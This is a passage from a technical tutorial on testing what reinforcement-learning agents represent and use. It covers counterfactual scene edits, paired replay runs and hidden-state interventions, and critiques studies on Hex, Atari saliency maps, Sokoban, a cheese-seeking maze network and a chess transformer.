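$$\text{interaction} = (\bar u_{11}-\bar u_{01})-(\bar u_{10}-\bar u_{00})$$

If high activation is 1 and low activation is 0, a food unit has a food effect of 1, a reward effect of 0 and an interaction of 0. For an expected-reward unit, these values are 0, 1 and 0. For a unit that responds only to rewarding food, they are ½, ½ and 1, so identifying it requires the interaction.

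The light has to be part of training. If the researcher only changes the reward rule for the test, the observation stays the same, so the activations can't change until the agent has eaten. The light also adds another possible explanation, which is that the unit might respond to the colour green. The researcher could test this with a second signal that has the same meaning, such as a pattern on the walls.

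For an agent that already exists, hunger can replace the light. A cow is worth more to a ForageWorld agent that is low on food than to one that is full, so a unit that tracks the cow's value should respond more strongly to the cow when the agent is hungry. Comparing hungry and full agents in the scenes without a cow shows how much of the difference comes from hunger alone.

A two-by-two design can also test the analysis method itself. In *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), a hidden process can disturb an agent's actions and can separately drive 12 irrelevant variables. The researchers can switch each connection on or off, and the process creates a misleading link between actions and irrelevant variables only when both are on. With both off, two methods that rely on observation alone identified which variables the agent could affect with F1 scores of 0.919 and 0.870, so a faulty implementation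 would not explain any failure with both on.

### Moving the agent, removing objects and replaying a path

A researcher can separate food from place by copying the same surroundings, including the cow, to several parts of the arena. The agent should walk to each copy, because teleporting it would make any running total of its movements stop matching its position, as a teleport trap does. A unit that does represent position may then appear to fail the test.

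If the researcher deletes a cow after it has left the agent's view, then until the agent looks at that place again, its observations and activations are the same as if the cow were still there. Any unit that appeared to track "a cow is nearby" will no longer match the simulator's record, which shows that it depended on memory or on a guess from the terrain. When the agent returns and finds the place empty, the researcher can see whether the unit's activation drops.

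To find out whether the network remembers the cow at all, the researcher has to remove it from the agent's past. This takes two runs along one path, with the same forced actions, one with the cow and one without. Each run carries its own hidden state forward. Once the cow is out of view in the first run, the two observations are identical again, and the difference

$$D(k) = u^{\text{cow}}_{k} - u^{\text{no cow}}_{k}$$

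at $k$ steps after that moment can only come from the agent having seen the cow. Position, terrain and recent movements are the same in both runs, so they can't explain it.

Before the cow first appears, the activations in the two runs should match exactly, which is a good check that nothing else has changed. A common cause of a mismatch is that all the animals draw random numbers from a single sequence. Deleting one cow then shifts the numbers that every other animal receives, and the rest of the world soon looks different. Giving each animal its own sequence prevents this.

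### Four objects on one path

One experiment applied this method to an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The researchers built a T-shaped maze and recorded a single run through it. At every step, they rendered four versions of the observation that differed only in whether the blue key, green key, red key or gem was at the target location. The network had no memory, so they could run it on each version separately.

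They averaged the activations of each channel (a set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image) over the whole image. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, and they did not find separate channels for separate objects. As the agent moved, the four curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation between versions of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

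The high correlations partly reflect the path and walls that all four versions share, because anything that varies along the path will vary in all of them. The evidence about the objects comes from the differences between the curves, which could reflect an object's colour as well as its role in the game, since the design changes both.

The objects' fixed order is another complication, because in training, a maze with a red key but no blue or green one is nearly finished. The researchers found that in ordinary episodes the average activations jump up each time the agent collects something, so their level may indicate how much is left to collect. Adding other uncollected keys while keeping the same object at the target would help to separate the effect of the target object from that of the amount left.

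### Purpose-built positions in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent on a 9-by-9 board. The agent combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They looked for nine concepts that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

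In recorded games, a bridge might tend to appear in winning positions or late in the game, so Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. They placed the pattern at different positions on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For the boards without the concept, they kept the same statistics but scattered the pattern's pieces, so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces.

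As a control, they moved every cell of each board to a new location, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and refitted the probes. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The probes were more accurate on the real boards for most concepts. The advantage was small for two patterns along the edges, perhaps because an edge pattern has fewer possible positions.

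The control does not rule out closeness as a confounder. The pieces of a bridge are close together, and rearranging them usually separates them, so the probe would succeed even if the network detected only closeness. A stricter comparison would leave the bridge where it is and put an enemy piece on one of its two empty cells.

The second half of the study tested whether the agent could use the concepts in play. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions in which only the correct reply avoids defeat. They included the threat of defeat because the agent gets no reward for winning quickly. From one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations, and it passed fewer of the tests without the threat. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful concepts to win.

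The other two concepts are about cells that a player should not bother to fill, such as "dead" cells, which can't affect the result. The trained agent played useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests for these concepts. This doesn't show that the network can't recognise such cells, because a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won.

The agent's performance on the built positions started to improve before the probes did. Its search can find a winning reply by looking ahead, even if the network doesn't encode the concept. Lovering and colleagues also point out that all their winning tests amount to interrupting an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so building the positions gave the concepts a new shared feature. They did not check whether the agent plays badly on the boards where a probe fails.

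### Changing an Atari game to test an explanation

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested such explanations with Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit.

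In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is often bright on saliency maps. If it is bright because it is a tunnel, it should stay bright wherever it is moved. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. They conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency. They measured saliency but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels.

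In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the screen in four ways, such as freezing it or setting it to random values, and recorded 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, although the saliency of the score hardly changed. The displayed score normally rises as the agent makes progress, so a unit that correlates with progress could be responding to this number.

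The third test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. With one type of saliency map, the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play was between −0.19 and −0.32 for each of the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer to the player or further away. After this change, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and between −0.01 and 0.13 for the other four, and none of those four correlations was significant.

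They interpret this as evidence that distance has little or no causal effect on saliency. A correlation produced by a third variable would mostly disappear under intervention, but this evidence is weakened because they moved only enemies that were already salient. That restriction narrows the range of saliency, which can shrink a correlation, and it left fewer samples, especially for the four less salient enemies.

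These agents had no memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes of this kind would not work well on recurrent agents, whose hidden states carry forward the effects of earlier changes. Restoring the saved hidden state before each new change avoids this problem.

### Scenes unlike anything in training

Editing a scene can change more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it also alters other relevant variables, and give teleporting the agent as an example. The edited scene can also be so unfamiliar that the network's response reveals little about how it normally works.

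Hiding the enemy in Pong raises this problem. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* describes a trained agent that beats the enemy easily but can't return the ball when the enemy is invisible. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports a similar failure in an agent with the maximum score, and concludes that the agent used the enemy's height to estimate the ball's. This is plausible because the two heights match closely, but the agent had trained with an enemy on the screen, so the enemy's absence alone might have disrupted the network.

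A better test keeps the enemy visible and breaks only the correlation between its height and the ball's. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable version of the Atari games, has a "lazy enemy" option for Pong, in which the enemy stays still after returning a shot until the player hits the ball. The enemy's height then no longer tracks the ball's when the agent needs to return the ball. Another option shifts the enemy sideways, which changes the picture but should leave the two heights matched. If an agent copes with the sideways shift but fails against the lazy enemy, it probably relied on the enemy's height.

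When testing activations, the researcher can pair each scene that changes the variable of interest with a control scene that has an equally large but irrelevant change, such as a rock moved the same distance as the cow. It also helps to measure how far each scene's hidden state is from the nearest hidden state recorded in ordinary play. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between ordinary episodes, the result may not apply to ordinary play.

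Sometimes two variables occur together in every training scene, so only an unfamiliar scene can separate them. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin that the agent has to reach is always at the end of the level during training. The network never has to distinguish the two, and a unit that responds there can be described equally well as responding to the coin or to the end of the level. Moving the coin to the middle of a level shows which one the unit follows in this new situation. It doesn't show that the other description was wrong during training.

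## Testing whether the agent uses the information

A probe can decode a variable from an agent's hidden state even if the agent never acts on it. Suppose an agent scores each of 20 possible actions with a weighted sum of its 512 hidden activations, so that the scores are $z = Wh + c$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the hidden state changes the scores by $W\delta$. Since $W$ has only 20 rows, at least 492 independent directions leave every score exactly as it was. If "cow on the left" lies along one of them, a probe can read it perfectly, but it has no effect on the current action. (It may still affect later actions, because the hidden state also feeds into the next one.)

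In trained networks too, probes can recover information that the network does not use, and recover little of the information that it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9 per cent accuracy on trials where the model answered wrongly.

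To find out whether an agent uses a variable, a researcher has to change the activations while keeping the observation the same, and see what the agent does.

### Four ways to edit a hidden state

Suppose a hungry ForageWorld agent has no cow in view and last saw one on its left. A probe decodes "left" from its hidden state, and in most such cases the agent goes left. The researcher can edit the hidden state in four standard ways. Almost any edit changes something, so the researcher should write down the expected behaviour before making the edit.

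The simplest edit silences a unit by fixing its activation at its average:

$$h_i \leftarrow \bar h_i$$

Setting the unit to zero is also common, but the unit may never normally take that value. If the unit stores which side the last cow was on, silencing it should make the agent go left and right about equally often, while the agent still walks up to cows it can see and drinks when thirsty. A general drop in reward would be much weaker evidence, since removing a part can make a system fail for many reasons, as the microprocessor study showed. The control is to silence randomly chosen units whose activations vary about as much.

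If many units share the information, the researcher can remove a direction instead. Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Then

$$h' = h - \hat w\,\hat w^\top(h-\bar h)$$

removes the variation along $\hat w$ and keeps the rest. The predicted behaviour is the same as for silencing. A new probe may still find the variable along another direction, so the researcher may have to fit and remove several in turn. Elazar and colleagues did this with language models in 2021. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they used the removal of an equal number of random directions as a control, and found that probing scores did not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

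Removing an equal number of random directions may not be a fair comparison for removing the probe's direction. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction accounts for 0.2 per cent of the variance on average. If the probe's direction accounts for 5 per cent, removing it removes about 25 times as much variance, so the random directions should match it in variance too.

Silencing and removal can show that the agent loses an ability. Adding a direction allows a more specific prediction:

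$$h' = h + \alpha\hat w$$

If $\hat w$ points towards "cow on the right" and the agent uses this information, adding $\alpha\hat w$ to its hidden state should make it go right. A reasonable size for $\alpha$ is the average difference between the two cases along $\hat w$, which is $\hat w^\top(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{left}})$, where each $\mu$ is an average hidden state. The probe's score after the edit is not evidence that the agent uses the information, because the edit raises that score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ whatever the network does.

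The usual control is to add random directions of the same length. With 99 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. In a large layer, the probe direction can easily have a larger effect than these controls, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction that the next layer uses (in 512 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.04). A stricter control is to add the probe direction for an unrelated variable, such as the agent's energy level.

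The fourth edit needs no probe. The researcher copies the activations of a set of units $S$ from another episode, the donor:

$$h_S \leftarrow h_S^{\text{donor}}$$

If the donor last saw a cow on its right, the edited agent should go right. The control is a second donor that last saw a cow on its left. Both donors also bring in unrelated information from other episodes, so the difference between their effects is the evidence about the cow's side.

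Paired runs with and without a cow make ideal donors because they differ only in what the agent saw. If the random numbers also match, copying the entire hidden state from one run to the other must reproduce the donor's behaviour exactly, so the researcher can start by comparing the two runs. If the agent behaves identically in both, its memory of the cow makes no difference in that situation, even if a probe can decode it. If the behaviour differs, copying smaller sets of units can show where the difference comes from.

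Any of these edits can change more than the researcher intended. Adding $\alpha\hat w$ shifts the score of another linear probe, with weights $u$, by $\alpha\,u^\top\hat w$, which is zero only if $u$ and $\hat w$ are at right angles. If the directions for "cow on the right" and "lake on the right" are not at right angles, a change in either score could explain why the agent turned. Subtracting the component of $\hat w$ along the lake direction before the edit keeps the lake probe's score unchanged.

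The researcher also has to check that the agent is still competent, using a measure strict enough to detect damage. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network that solves mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Disabling either state at every step barely changed the accuracy of individual symbols in the network's answers, but the rate of valid paths fell by 32.5 per cent with one state disabled and by 8.5 per cent with the other disabled.

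### Shifting the predictions of a world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment, so that an agent can train on its predictions. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, using 10,000 frames from each game. In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, 58 per cent in its vertical position and over 99 per cent in the paddle's position.

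Zhang then added the probes' directions to the activations in layer 5 of IRIS, on Breakout only. Zhang measured the effect by the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. For all three positions, the correlation between the size of the edit, $|\alpha|$, and the divergence was 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network functionally uses the representations.

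That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any direction could produce it. For small edits, the divergence $D$ grows with the square of the edit's size:

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^\top F\,\hat w$$

Here the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each activation. If the values of $|\alpha|$ are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is about $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$. Any random direction that affects the predictions would give the same correlation, and Zhang reports no random-direction control.

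The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, a ratio of about 16. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position. The difference could also arise because a shift of 40 is a larger step, relative to the normal range, for the paddle than for the ball. A better test would turn the edited predictions back into pictures and check that the ball had moved the right way while the paddle, bricks and score stayed the same.

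IRIS encodes each frame as 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. Zhang also tested whether the choice of replacement value matters when silencing a token, by replacing each one in turn with zeros, an average or a random alternative. The three methods ranked the tokens' importance in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.92.

### Changing a Sokoban agent's route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made a much more specific prediction in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Their agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board. They fitted linear probes to a layer's 32 activations for a single square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would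 next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. To change this, they added a probe's weight vector for the desired answer $k$ to the activations at square $(x,y)$:

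$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent (or the box) had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which builds a check of competence into the score. They used 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for a box's route, each set consisting of 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length:

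| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better every time, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often. Each percentage is an average over five probes. For random vectors on the agent's path, the standard deviation was between 33 and 38 percentage points. This is possible only if at least one of the five random probes in each layer worked in more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. A stricter control would add trained vectors for the wrong directions to the same squares.

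Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit by multiplying the vectors by a scaling factor, and found that very low and very high values both reduced the success rate. They suggest that weak edits don't change the plan enough and strong ones push the activations outside their normal range.

In another 200 levels, they tested whether an edit could improve the agent's play. The agent normally fails all of these levels because it immediately pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it needs to enter. It can solve most of them if it has to wait a few steps first, which gives the network time for more computation. Adding vectors for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

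The vectors' effectiveness varied by layer, and probe accuracy did not predict this variation. In layer 2, the vectors for the agent's path worked very well, but those for the box were no better than random, even though the probes decoded the direction of a push best in that layer. Their F1 scores there were 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 in the other two layers.

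### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations matching the maze's layout. By looking at plots, the researchers identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location.

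They first replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. In each of 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The difference supports the label, but the 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry something else.

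A further control used 11 random channels. This time, the measure was the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the location of the cheese added 0.38 percentage points to the effect of the tracking channels and nothing to that of the random ones. But about 70 per cent of the tracking channels' effect was present even when the location matched. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They also note that many trivial changes and a few important ones can produce the same average.

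They then tried to direct the network to chosen places by setting one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited the single activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. This measure is lenient, because an agent with a 0.647 chance of taking each correct action has about a 1.3 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

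In a last experiment, they recorded the activations at the starting square with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference at every later step:

$$h' = h - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}})$$

In 100 mazes, this edit made the network much less likely to head for the cheese where the routes separate. The edit must work at the starting square, because there it makes the activations identical to those of a maze without cheese. The main finding is that the same vector still works after the agent has moved. It also worked in another maze with the cheese in the same place.

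Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had no effect, so the vector can't be used to both raise and lower the agent's attraction to cheese. Subtracting it is usually like hiding the cheese, but in a few mazes the network behaved differently than it did when the cheese was actually removed.

### Removing pieces from a chess network's board

In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to continue chess games from lists of moves. They fitted linear probes to identify the piece on each square, then subtracted the probe's vector for the piece that the network was about to move. If the network uses this information, its next move should be legal on a board without that piece.

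The edit raised the average share of the network's probability on moves that would be legal on the changed board from 41.0 to 88.8 per cent. A random vector of the same length left the network's top-ranked move unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's vector. The edit therefore had a strong and mostly appropriate effect, but three variations on it did much worse.

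The first was editing late layers. The probes were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, but the edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and less well after that. Davis and colleagues suggest that by the late layers the network has already used the board to compute its move.

They also built probes from sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Edits based on these probes scored only slightly above the 41.0 per cent achieved without an edit. The researchers think the autoencoders' features don't correspond to the pieces and squares of chess.

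The third variation used the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game. The network then put only 55.0 per cent of its probability on moves that were legal on the original board, and 62.0 per cent on moves that were legal on the later one. However, Davis and colleagues added the later activations to the current ones instead of replacing them, so the network received a mixture of two positions. Each player's move normally takes two tokens, so six tokens later it is also the other player's turn. The result is therefore not evidence against copying activations by replacement.

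### What a failed edit can mean

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small experiment on a personal blog, two agents in a 9-by-7 grid have to reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors, and neither receives the other's goal. A probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the partner's corridor no better than chance at the start (an F1 score of 0.344) but well by step five (0.903). Adding the probe's vector for a corridor to the hidden state shifted the action probabilities slightly at that step but did not change the agent's longer-term behaviour, a failure that could have several causes. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, at 1.35 times the size.

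According to the author, the direction was wrong because the network's choice of action depends on different directions from the one the probe found. This can easily happen when a probe cancels noise by subtracting unit B, which carries only noise, from unit A, which carries the event and the same noise. An edit along the probe's direction then raises A and lowers B by the same amount. If the next layer uses A + B, the edit has no effect, whereas a real event would, because it raises only A. Adding the difference between the average hidden states with and without the event avoids this problem, because it also raises only A.

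*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides evidence that probes can rely on features that matter little to the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Alternatively, the agent may not use the information, at least in the situation tested. In the corridor experiment, each agent has its own assigned goal, so a different expectation about its partner may give it no reason to change course. A fairer test would use moments when both agents are about to enter the same bottleneck, because an agent's expectation about its partner should then affect whether it waits.

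The network may also have a second copy of the information, as the maze network seems to have for the cheese. If a researcher edits one copy, the other can still guide the agent. To check for this, the researcher can fit probes to other units and later layers before the edit and read them afterwards. If the probes still give the old value, a copy has survived.

In a recurrent network, new input can overwrite the edit. If each hidden state is half the previous one and half new input, only about 3 per cent of the edit remains after five steps. In the corridor experiment, the agent can watch its partner move, so even if the edit worked at first, the next few observations could restore the correct expectation. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem in Sokoban by repeating their edits. If repeating the edit works where a single edit failed, the single edit was probably overwritten.

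### Why a successful edit does not prove the label

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even if the researcher has slightly mislabeled what it changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Editing the board position decoded from its activations changed its predicted moves to suit the edited board. The network's encoding of the two kinds of piece is closer to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, than to "black" and "white". Both pairs of labels predict the same result on black's turns, so a researcher who used "black" and "white" would discover the mistake only by testing edits on white's turns.

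The Sokoban result has a similar ambiguity. The agent can never step onto a wall, so the correct answer for a wall square is always "never", and the probe's "never" vector may partly mean "wall". If the edit made the short route look blocked, the agent would take the long route even though the edit had not directly changed a plan. When Bush and colleagues used only the direction vectors, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. Much of that result therefore depends on the "never" vectors.

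The researcher could use target squares to distinguish the two meanings. A box can end up on a target that the agent never enters, but a box can't enter a wall. The researcher could take the "never" vector for the agent's path and add it at a target square. If the agent then stops pushing boxes onto that target, the vector is having the same effect as a wall.
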